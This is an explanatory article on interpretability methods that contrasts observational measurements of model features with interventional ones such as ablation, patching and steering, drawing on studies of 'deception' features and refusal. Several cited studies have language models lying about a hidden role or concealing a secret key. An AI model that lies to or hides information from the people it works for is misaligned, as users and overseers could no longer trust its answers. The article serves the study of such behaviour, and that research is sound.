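# Keeping observational and interventional evidence apart in interpretability datasets

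## Observational and interventional results in interpretability records

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers it computes internally. Most current work is on large language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every possible next token. Researchers publish their findings in papers and datasets. The datasets often have a row for each internal part of a model and a column for each type of measurement.

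Some of those measurements are observational readouts, for which a researcher runs the model undisturbed and records what happens inside it. Others are interventional effects, for which the researcher alters something inside the model during the run and records how the output changes. A readout can show that some internal part is active whenever the model lies, but finding out whether the model would stop lying without that part requires an intervention. Both kinds of result are recorded as numbers, so they look alike in a table.

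### Basic terms and methods

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. A standard transformer language model is a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. A component is any internal part that someone measures or alters, such as a neuron, a layer, a direction in activation space, or an attention head (which moves information between token positions).

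Single neurons are awkward to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, gives the usual explanation, which is that networks hold more concepts than they have neurons by storing them as nearly perpendicular directions. A feature is one such direction, which researchers treat as a unit and usually give a text label. A feature labeled "deception" will serve as a running example.

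Researchers commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), the encoder turns an activation vector h into z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc), a much longer vector in which most entries are zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of h as zW_dec + b_dec. The entry z_j is how strongly feature j fires, and row j of W_dec is the feature's direction, d_j. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few active features, without any reference to deception. A person or another language model proposes that label afterwards, after reading the texts on which the feature fires most strongly.

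In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for lying and deception. They warned against reading too much into these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To train a probe for deception, researchers collect activations from runs in which the model gave deceptive answers and runs in which it gave truthful ones, then fit the classifier to distinguish the two sets while the model stays frozen. The probe's input can be the whole vector h or, as in the example below, only the activation of one feature.

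Ablation, activation patching and steering change the run itself:

- **Ablation** removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. With the "deception" feature at zero, a researcher checks whether the model lies less often.
- **Activation patching** replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. The researcher copies the feature's activation from a run in which the model told the truth, pastes it into a run in which the model lied, and measures the change in output.
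- **Steering** adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs: h_new = h + α·d_j. A positive α pushes the activations along the "deception" direction and a negative α pushes them the opposite way.

Ablating or patching every component separately takes too much compute when there are millions of features. Researchers therefore often use a derived attribution, which estimates an intervention's effect from weights, gradients or a substitute model without carrying it out. A common version multiplies the component's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the component changes slightly, to approximate how much of the output would be lost if the component were removed. Zhang and colleagues treat gradient scores as a fast way to shortlist candidates, because a real intervention is a large change and the network may not respond to it linearly.

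### One row of an imagined dataset

Here is how a dataset might store the "deception" feature. The values are imaginary.

| Feature | Label | Top-activating texts | Probe accuracy | Explanation score | Attribution weight | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/48113 | deception | "she hid the letter and smiled"; "he swore they had never met" | 0.91 | 84 | 0.37 | +0.02 |

The layout loosely follows that of a feature page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. According to Neuronpedia's documentation page *SAE Features*, a feature page shows the top activations, the output tokens most associated with the feature and, for many features, an automatic explanation. Some explanations have a score out of 100.

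The top-activating texts are the inputs on which the feature fires most strongly. In this row they are sentences about people deceiving each other, which leaves open whether the feature fires when the model itself is lying. The probe accuracy of 91% bears on that question. It is how often a classifier given only this feature's activation correctly identifies whether the model's answer is a lie.

The explanation score measures how well the label "deception" describes when the feature fires. Another language model usually assigns the score.

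The attribution weight estimates how much the feature contributes to the model's preference for the false answer over the true one, assuming the network responds linearly. This estimate was made without removing the feature. The steering effect, by contrast, comes from altering the run by adding the feature's direction at a fixed strength, which increased false answers by two in every hundred.

So the row pairs a high probe accuracy with a steering effect near zero. Steering real features can have similarly little effect. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) put language models into a party game in which a player with a hidden role gains by lying about it. Turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the model from lying about its role. In a smaller model, most features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not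 even activate during the lies. These results are preliminary and come from few trials, but they are enough to show that labeling a feature does not replace testing what it does.

Other "deception" features do have large effects. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) studied features in Qwen3-4B from transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate what a layer computes. Deception here meant withholding a secret key that the prompt said to keep hidden, which is much narrower than lying to win a game. The paper listed a feature only if steering it flipped the model's answer. Steering the ten most frequent features downwards made the model reveal the key in every case where it had been hiding it. Steering them upwards turned 21% of the open answers into concealing ones, but it also turned half of the concealing answers into open ones, which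 is odd for a direction that supposedly promotes deception. Two rows with the same label can therefore describe different behaviours and different causal effects.

Templeton and colleagues treated two claims about individual features separately. The first, which they called specificity, is that the concept is reliably present when the feature fires. The second is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour in a relevant way.

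### Observing a value and setting it

Causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, has a notation that distinguishes observational from interventional results. Let h be the value of an activation and y a behaviour, such as a lie. Then p(y | h) is the probability of y among runs in which the activation happened to take the value h, and p(y | do(h)) is the probability of y when someone sets the activation to h and lets the rest of the computation run.

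*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines such an intervention as replacing a variable's usual computation with a constant. Earlier parts of the network then no longer affect the variable, but later parts still respond to it. Steering is also an intervention, though it fits this definition a little loosely because it shifts an activation without fixing its final value.

Suppose a researcher runs 200 prompts, half of which mention a secret. On the 100 prompts with a secret, the "deception" feature fires every time and the model lies 92 times. On the other 100, the feature never fires and the model lies 10 times. So p(lie | feature on) is 0.92 and p(lie | feature off) is 0.10. A classifier that uses only the feature correctly labels 92 lies and 90 non-lies, or 182 of the 200 cases, which gives the accuracy of 0.91 in the imagined row.

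Now suppose that another pathway, which also responds to the secret, causes the lies. The researcher ablates the feature on all 200 prompts, and the model still lies 102 times, as before, so p(lie | do(feature off)) = 0.51. When the researcher forces the feature on for all 200 prompts, the model lies 106 times, so p(lie | do(feature on)) = 0.53. The interventional difference is two percentage points, compared with an observational difference of 82.

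The secret in the prompt is what statisticians call a confounder, a common cause of two things that have little influence on each other. Confounding can easily arise in networks because the activations and the output all depend on the same prompt. More data of the same kind will not remove it. With 200,000 prompts, the researcher would know the 0.92 and the 0.10 more precisely but still would not know the 0.51.

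Researchers in medicine and economics often have to rely on observational evidence because they cannot, for example, assign people to smoke for thirty years. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate a neural network's internal variables with perfect precision, which they cannot do with brains or economies. Anyone with access to the weights can run a missing intervention. When a record lacks one, the likely reasons are cost or that nobody thought it necessary.

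### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. These levels are commonly called the "Ladder of Causation" (*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, 2026). *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues that interpretability needs the vocabulary of causal inference, applies the ladder to refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request.

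At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts that the model refused and prompts that it complied with, then tests whether the activations h at some layer predict the outcome y. Formally, the test is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable from this layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusals.

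In an interventional experiment, the researcher replaces the layer's activations with a chosen value h̃ and compares the resulting refusal rate, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the ordinary rate. If the rates differ, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The difference does not show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist under a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals).

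A counterfactual question is about a single event. For example, if a particular prompt jailbroke the model, what change in the activations would have made it refuse on that occasion? An average over many prompts cannot settle this, and Joshi and colleagues argue that patching alone cannot either, because the answer also requires a model of what to hold fixed. If the question fully specifies a different activation vector, rerunning the prompt with that vector and the same weights and random seed probably answers it directly. But if the question is what would have happened had the model not "represented danger", someone has to say which activations count as not representing danger.

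Joshi and colleagues state the general rule that evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next. Its mathematical basis is a 2022 proof by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine interventional or counterfactual quantities. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the result.

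The rule places the imagined row's top-activating texts, probe accuracy and explanation score at the level of association, and its steering effect at the level of intervention. The attribution weight is harder to classify because it estimates an interventional quantity from a run in which nobody intervened. No column contains a counterfactual. Statisticians would say that the columns have different estimands, which are the exact quantities that measurements are meant to estimate.

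### How the difference gets lost

The person who filled in the row knew whether each number was an observational readout, a derived attribution or an interventional effect, but no field records this evidence type. Another user may then download fifty thousand such rows to find the features that matter most for deception. That user may sort by probe accuracy because that column has the fewest gaps, or may pool the columns, combining several results into one score, ranking or estimate.

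With the explanation score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the four numbers for feature 48113 average 0.535. A hypothetical second feature with a probe accuracy of 0.60, an explanation score of 50, an attribution weight of 0.30 and a steering effect of +0.40 would average 0.45. Averaging therefore ranks feature 48113 higher, even though steering it barely changes the model's answers and steering the second feature changes 40 in 100.

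A label like "deception" makes the mistake easier because it sounds like the name of a cause. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in a small Qwen model that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its top-activating texts. Without steering, the model produced such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When they turned the feature up to the highest strength they tried, the rate fell to zero. The label described when the feature fired, and a reader who used it to predict the feature's effect would have expected the rate to rise.

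An auditor could easily read a ranking like this and report that feature 48113 "drives" deceptive answers. A developer who trusted the report would suppress the feature before release and consider the problem solved, but the model would still lie 102 times on the 200 prompts above.

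## What each kind of measurement can establish

The imagined "deception" feature predicted lies well but barely affected them. A network with two features is enough to show that this mismatch between prediction and effect can be complete, even when every measurement is perfect.

### Two features with opposite rankings

Let c be a concept that is 1 on half of all prompts and 0 on the rest, such as whether the prompt mentions a secret. Feature A always equals c, but no later part of the network uses it. Feature B equals c on 90% of prompts, and its errors are split evenly between false positives and false negatives. The output y copies B.

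A researcher guesses c correctly from feature A on all 100 prompts, and from feature B on 90 of them. The researcher then forces each feature to 1 on all the prompts, then to 0, and counts how often y is 1.

| Feature | Accuracy in reading c | Share of outputs equal to 1, feature forced to 1 | Share of outputs equal to 1, feature forced to 0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
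| B | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

A ranks first by accuracy and B ranks first by effect, and both measurements are correct. A is the better one to read for monitoring c, since B misses one case in ten. Changing the output requires altering B, so A's perfect accuracy is not a reason to ablate A.

A feature can predict the output perfectly without affecting it. If the researcher had used the features to predict the output instead of the concept, B would have scored 1.0 and A 0.9, which is the right ranking. But suppose the network also contains a feature B′ that copies B and that no other part of the network uses. B′ would also score 1.0, even though it has no effect on the output.

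### Can anything in a transparent network be merely correlational?

A network has no hidden variables. Its activations follow from the prompt, the weights and any random seed, and a researcher can read all of these. Geiger and colleagues grant that researchers already have every causal fact about a model at the lowest level, since its weights and activation functions account for everything it does. It can therefore seem odd to call any measurement of a network merely correlational.

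The objection is correct about what someone with the weights could work out. But a probe's accuracy is calculated from pairs of activations and labels, without using any of the weights that come after the activation. Imagine a second network that is identical to the first except that its output copies B′ instead of B. On every prompt, the two networks have the same activations and the same output, so every probe and every list of top-activating texts will be the same for both. Yet forcing B to a new value changes the output of only the first network. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

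Determinism doesn't remove the need for interventions either. The causal models that Geiger and colleagues define contain no probabilities, only variables and a function that computes each one. In those models, one variable is a direct cause of another if there is some setting of all the other variables in which changing the first changes the second. A record of undisturbed runs doesn't include the effects of such changes. The probabilities come from the choice of prompts. B's accuracy of 0.9 depends on both the network and the set of prompts, and it would rise to 1.0 on a set that left out the difficult tenth.

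In a network this small, a researcher could skip the intervention and check the weight between A and the output, which is zero. Weights in real transformers are seldom this easy to interpret because all the components read from and write to the same residual stream. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the resulting problem as interference. Two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them, but that weight has no effect on what the model does. The weights still determine what an intervention would change, but a researcher has to calculate it by rerunning the model with the intervention in place or estimating what a rerun would show.

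### Effects calculated without an intervention

Derived attributions are such estimates. They use the network's connections, which a probe does not, so they correctly give A a score of zero in the toy network. Each common type also computes some quantity exactly, though usually one narrower than the effect of an intervention.

**Direct logit attribution** works backwards from the output. A logit is the model's score for a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The model computes it by rescaling the final residual stream, a step called normalisation, and multiplying the result by a fixed vector for that token. Since the residual stream is a sum of everything that the components added to it, the logit splits into a sum as well. If component i added the vector o_i, the scale factor on this prompt was s and the token's vector is u, then the component's share is

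u · o_i / s

For one prompt, with s at its recorded value, the shares add up exactly to the logit (apart from any constant term). They leave out the effect a component has by changing the inputs of later components, and this indirect effect can be large. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compares direct effects with total effects and reports two components whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, because their indirect effects nearly cancelled the direct ones. Ranking components by direct contribution would have placed both far too high.

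**Attribution patching** is a fast estimate of what activation patching would find. Kramár and colleagues write the true effect of patching component n as

I(n) = L(x_clean | do(n ← n(x_noise))) − L(x_clean)

Here x_clean is a prompt on which the behaviour occurs, x_noise is a comparison prompt, and L is a measure of the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits. The estimate replaces the rerun with a straight line:

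Î(n) = (n(x_noise) − n(x_clean)) · ∂L/∂n

Both activations and the gradient at the clean activation are exact. The method is approximate because it assumes that the gradient stays constant between the two activations. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass to produce an estimate for every component, whereas patching each neuron separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from 2022, would take 2.7 billion runs.

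The gradient's straight-line estimate fails badly where the network's response is flat. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and its score of 8 on the clean prompt puts 99.97% of its attention on one of them. On the comparison prompt, the score is −1 and that token gets 27%. Because the curve is almost flat at 8, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.3 percentage points, but the real fall is 73 points. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in the parts of attention heads that determine where the heads attend. Other misses came from cancellation. When a component helps through one path and hurts through another, a small error in either estimate can make the estimated total orders of magnitude too small.

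Their improved method recalculates the attention step properly and repeats the gradient calculation with one layer's contribution removed at a time. They still treat the resulting ranking as a shortlist and rerun the model with the top components patched. This catches components that the estimate ranked too high but not those it ranked too low, so they also patch random subsets of the remainder to bound what they might have missed. Verifying a component therefore changes the evidence type of its score from a derived attribution to an interventional effect.

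**Attribution graphs** come from a substitute model. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a set of features that imitates the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process every token position separately. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers put these features in place of the MLPs, add whatever correction makes each output match the original, and freeze the attention patterns and scale factors at their recorded values. The connections between features in this local replacement model are then linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

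A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight that links the two. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before thresholding, and the substitute's output exactly matches the original's.

The construction guarantees both matches, so neither is evidence that the original model works the way the graph shows. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the two models behave identically only on the given input, because the corrections are specific to it. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says the correction terms "absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture". When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest substitute for an 18-layer model without the corrections or the frozen values, its most likely next token agreed with the original's on 50% of test prompts.

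An ablation inside the substitute cannot test whether the graph holds in the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, explains that such a test agrees with the graph by definition, because the graph came from the substitute. The ablation has to be done in the original model, as Ameisen and colleagues did for pairs of features. They compared the graph's influence scores with the effect of ablating the upstream feature on the downstream one. The rank correlation was 0.72, so an edge is a good guide to which interventions to try, but the scores will still put many pairs in the wrong order. They also compared wider disturbances in the two models. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

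The graphs also omit any influence that works by changing where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed in their steering experiments too, so those experiments could not have revealed such influence.

### Why interventional effects are not all alike

Rerunning a model after altering it establishes whether that alteration changed the output. The size and meaning of the change depend on which alteration the researcher chose.

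The "ablation effect" of a feature depends on the value that replaces it. Setting feature B in the toy network to zero makes every output 0, which changes the 50 outputs that were 1 and leaves the other 50 alone. Zero is the value B takes when c is absent, so it does not mean "no information" here. Replacing B with its average sets it to 0.5 on every prompt, a value it never has in an ordinary run. Resampled ablation gives B its value from another prompt chosen at random, which on average changes half of the outputs in each group.

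Researchers replace activations with zeros, averages, or values from other real prompts, which is called resampling. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and averages push the network too far from activations that could actually occur. This is a good reason to prefer resampling for studying how the model normally works, but the result then depends on which other prompts the researcher draws from.

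The direction of a patch also affects what it measures. Noising starts from a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and copies in a component's value from a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and copies in the clean value. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, documents noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency.

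*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses logic gates to show that noising and denoising the same component can have very different effects. Suppose the output is 1 only when components P and Q are both 1, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising P changes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Denoising P has no effect because Q is still 0. If the output instead needs only one of them to be 1, noising P has no effect because Q is still 1, while denoising P restores the output. An effect of zero can therefore mean that a component is irrelevant, that another component can substitute for it, or that it works only in combination with another.

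Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the gap between the two effects a formula. Write Y(x, m) for the output when the rest of the model runs on prompt x while the component has its value from prompt m. Then:

- noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)
- denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
- interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

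The interaction is how much the component's effect depends on the state of everything around it. For P, it is +1 when the output requires both components and −1 when either one is enough. It is zero if the later computation only adds the contributions together. This is not generally guaranteed in transformers, because the residual stream always carries information past the patched component, and later nonlinear steps combine that information with the component's output.

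How much this matters depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by each effect. On a grammar task where the clean and corrupted prompts differ in one word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On indirect object identification, the correlation was as low as 0.15, in GPT-2 medium.

Indirect object identification is a standard test task. A typical prompt is "After Ana and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", and the correct next word is "Ana". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. In their account, Name Mover heads copy the right name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads keep the Name Movers from attending to the repeated name. They also ablated whole groups of heads together and found backup heads, some of which do the Name Movers' job.

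One of the Name Movers has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at +2.575 logits. Its interaction is −2.281, so its noising effect is only +0.294, which ranks twelfth. Four of the backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising misses a different part of the circuit, ranking most of the heads that help to detect the repeated name far too low.

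Effects for single heads also don't add up to effects for groups. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise this preference while the circuit is intact and lower it once the circuit is ablated. A single "patching effect" per head therefore depends on the patching direction, the prompts and the state of the other heads, whether or not the dataset records them.

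### Unnatural activations and dormant pathways

Even a patch that uses only values from natural activations can create an activation that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. A patch that combines the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point, (r, 0), with the vertical coordinate of the top point, (0, r), produces (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that the same can happen for most shapes, and they measured such shifts in real models with three common methods.

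A shift of this kind is harmless if it lies along directions that later layers ignore, because the output is then unchanged. It is more worrying if the unnatural activation switches on a pathway that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs. The output may then change just as the researcher predicted, but for a different reason, or the model may change in some way that nobody measured. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. A developer who only wants to suppress a behaviour by steering may not care which pathway is responsible, but the pathway matters a great deal to someone who says that the model normally uses it to produce the behaviour.

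Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden values in which this goes wrong. It takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₁ has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always 0, so it is dormant. h₃ carries x to the output.

Now patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which excludes h₃ altogether, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

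1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) in the source run and (1, 0, 1) in the target run.
2. Their lengths along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
3. Adding that difference along v adds (2, 2, 0) to the target, which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch changes the output exactly as patching h₃ would. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would do nothing, because h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is 0 in both runs. Patching the combined direction works because h₁ differs between the runs and the patch carries that difference into h₂.

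Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. On the task with the two names, they searched one MLP for a direction that would carry the order of the names. Patching the best direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the network ignores, the cut shrank to 13.5%. Patching the MLP's whole activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference, by 8%. A direction that they found in the residual stream held up much better: its effect was 140.7% before they removed the ignored part and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

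Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the removal test to h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine, and it failed too. With the ignored part removed, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues add that patching along the MLP direction flipped the model's prediction in at most 4.2% of cases, and they take this as a failure to find anything relevant.

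The reply weakens the removal test as a general detector, and Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the roles in their toy network depend on the choice of axes. But the comparison with the whole MLP does not rely on that test, and it counts against the claim that this layer normally carries the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues consider the alternative that the layer holds two real signals which cancel out, and they find it implausible. Both sides accept that the patch changes the output, but they dispute whether that shows anything about an ordinary run.

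### What patching one site at a time leaves open

Suppose a researcher avoids all these problems, finds that patching one attention head moves a logit difference by 0.5, and uses that number in an account of a larger circuit. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out when patching can show whether the head would still contribute 0.5 if a head upstream of it changed.

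Let a number a summarise the output of an upstream head and a number b the output of a downstream head, with values a₀ and b₀ on the unaltered prompt. Suppose the connection between them is affine, so that b = ma + q for some constants m and q. If the researcher patches the upstream head, the downstream head recomputes and the pair (a, b) lies on the sloping line b = ma + q. If the researcher patches the downstream head, a stays at a₀ and the pair lies on the vertical line a = a₀. Patching one head at a time can therefore produce only pairs on these two lines, however many prompts the researcher uses.

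Now take any hypothesis about how the output depends on a and b, and add to it a multiple of

(a − a₀)(b − ma − q)

The left bracket is zero everywhere on the vertical line, and the right bracket is zero everywhere on the sloping line. The old and new hypotheses therefore make the same prediction for every single-site patch. Kadu and colleagues define the experiment's blind space as the set of all such differences that it cannot detect.

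For example, suppose the downstream head's value b equals the upstream head's value a unless the researcher changes b directly, and both are 0 on the unaltered prompt. One hypothesis is that the output equals b, and another is that it equals b + a(b − a). If the researcher sets a to 1, b also becomes 1 and both hypotheses predict 1. If the researcher sets only b to 2, both predict 2. If the researcher sets a to 1 and b to 2 in the same run, the first hypothesis predicts 2 and the second predicts 3.

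The size of the blind space depends on which hypotheses the researcher considers. Kadu and colleagues use the example of cubic polynomials, which have 10 coefficients in two variables. Single-site patching gives data along two lines, one for each site. Each line can supply four constraints, but the lines share the unaltered point, so the total is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. That leaves three of the 10 dimensions, or 30.0%, undetermined. With five sites there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, which leaves 40 dimensions, or 71.4%, undetermined. Patching the sites jointly, on a full grid with at least four values for each site, would determine all the coefficients.

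These percentages are proved, but they describe a space of hypotheses on idealised connections, not the probability that a published circuit is wrong. They also depend on the connection being affine. If it is a normalisation step, in the simplified form the paper analyses, single-site patching can miss only terms of degree five or higher. If it is a simple softmax (the function that turns attention scores into shares) or a gate, single-site patching cannot completely miss any polynomial term. The blind part of the cubic class is therefore empty in all three cases.

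Trained models were less extreme. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In every run, single-site patching had some sensitivity to every cubic hypothesis, because real activations scatter around the line. But it was often a weak test. In 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted by the formula would have been more than ten times as visible, in mean square, under joint patching. The researchers label this result post hoc because they had collected and inspected the runs before settling on the analysis.

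How visible an interaction would be says nothing about whether the network contains one. To find out, Kadu and colleagues went back to the names task in GPT-2 small and set the outputs of an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover head together. If Y(u, v) is the logit difference when the S-Inhibition head has the replacement output u and the Name Mover has the replacement output v, with 0 standing for a head's unaltered output, they calculated

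T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T is the change in the Name Mover's effect once the S-Inhibition head has changed. In the median run, T's typical size was 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect. Individual states could deviate more, and the largest deviation within a run had a median of 17.4%.

Nobody could have learned this from the single-site data. A cubic model that the researchers fitted to those data predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, while guessing zero gave an error of 0.010.

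Kadu and colleagues then preregistered a replication and ran it on 24 new prompts built from eight sentence templates. The interaction met both of their criteria for being small in all eight templates. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of those heads' interactions were too close to numerical noise. Their rule required every criterion to pass, so they still call the result exploratory. The experiment also forced the Name Mover's output, so it did not test whether the S-Inhibition head changes what the Name Mover writes.

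Kadu and colleagues measured an interaction of 2.62% when they changed a single upstream head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured −2.281 logits for a Name Mover in the same circuit, but they switched everything around the head from one prompt to another. Both results can be right, because a Name Mover's effect can persist when one upstream head changes and mostly disappear when everything around it changes.

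## Experiments that take both measurements on the same components

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's short explanations of what neurons in GPT-2 XL respond to. In their observational mode, they checked whether a neuron fired on all the texts that mention the concept in its explanation and on no others. In their intervention mode, they checked whether changing the neuron's activation changed what the model did with the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect.

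Researchers have since measured both readouts and effects for SAE features, probe directions and whole layers. Ranking components by readout often gives a different order from ranking them by effect, as it did for the toy network, but in some experiments the readout predicts the effect well.

### Features that detect words and features that produce them

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored 100 random SAE features from every layer of two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They first listed 20 tokens for each feature using the logit lens, a technique that estimates which tokens a feature promotes. It multiplies the feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into logits.

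The input score is a readout. Arad and colleagues took up to 100 texts on which the feature fires strongly and found the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of those tokens that are on the feature's list.

The output score comes from an intervention that amplifies the feature while the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience,". The score uses the listed token that the model ranks highest under amplification. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, the score is how much the amplification raises (1 − r/V) · p.

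Few features scored high on both. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third it was the other way round. One feature in layer 8 had a list of spellings of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering it hard made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature affected the output, but not by producing the word on its list. A feature in layer 22 with "hair" on its list had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

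Arad and colleagues then steered the features and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features and 1.1 to 1.4 over those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size did not show this gain. Depth explains part of the gain, because most high-scoring features are in late layers, but filtering by output score also raised the average within those layers, where it was about 0.8 before filtering.

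This test is a little circular, because the output score is itself a brief steering experiment and both measurements use the same token list. A fairer test is AxBench, a steering benchmark in which another language model judges the text. Filtering by output score raised the SAE result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement in the abstract of Arad and colleagues' paper comes from comparing with the lower scores that AxBench's creators had reported. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gains are 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter.

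### Ablating the features behind a truth probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether one can find the features that matter by looking up which ones point the same way as a probe's weights. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions incorrectly and took a probe direction w that separates true statements from false ones at layer 20. The probe's AUROC was 0.98, which is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one (0.5 is guessing).

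In the notation used for SAEs above, the probe's score splits approximately into contributions from features:

w · h ≈ Σ z_j (w · d_j)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked all 16,384 features by the size of w · d_j, which measures how well a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by a derived attribution, the average size of the gradient of logit("True") − logit("False") with respect to z_j. The top 200 features in the two rankings shared only 22 members, which is more than the two or three expected by chance, but the rank correlation over all features was 0.10.

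They then ablated sets of features by subtracting z_j d_j from the residual stream, and counted how often the model's answer flipped. These are the averages over five runs with 16 features in each set:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
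| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features best aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as removing the shared features, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the edit does not explain why fewer answers flipped, because removing the aligned features took away 13.9% of the residual stream's length, while removing the shared ones took away only 5.7%.

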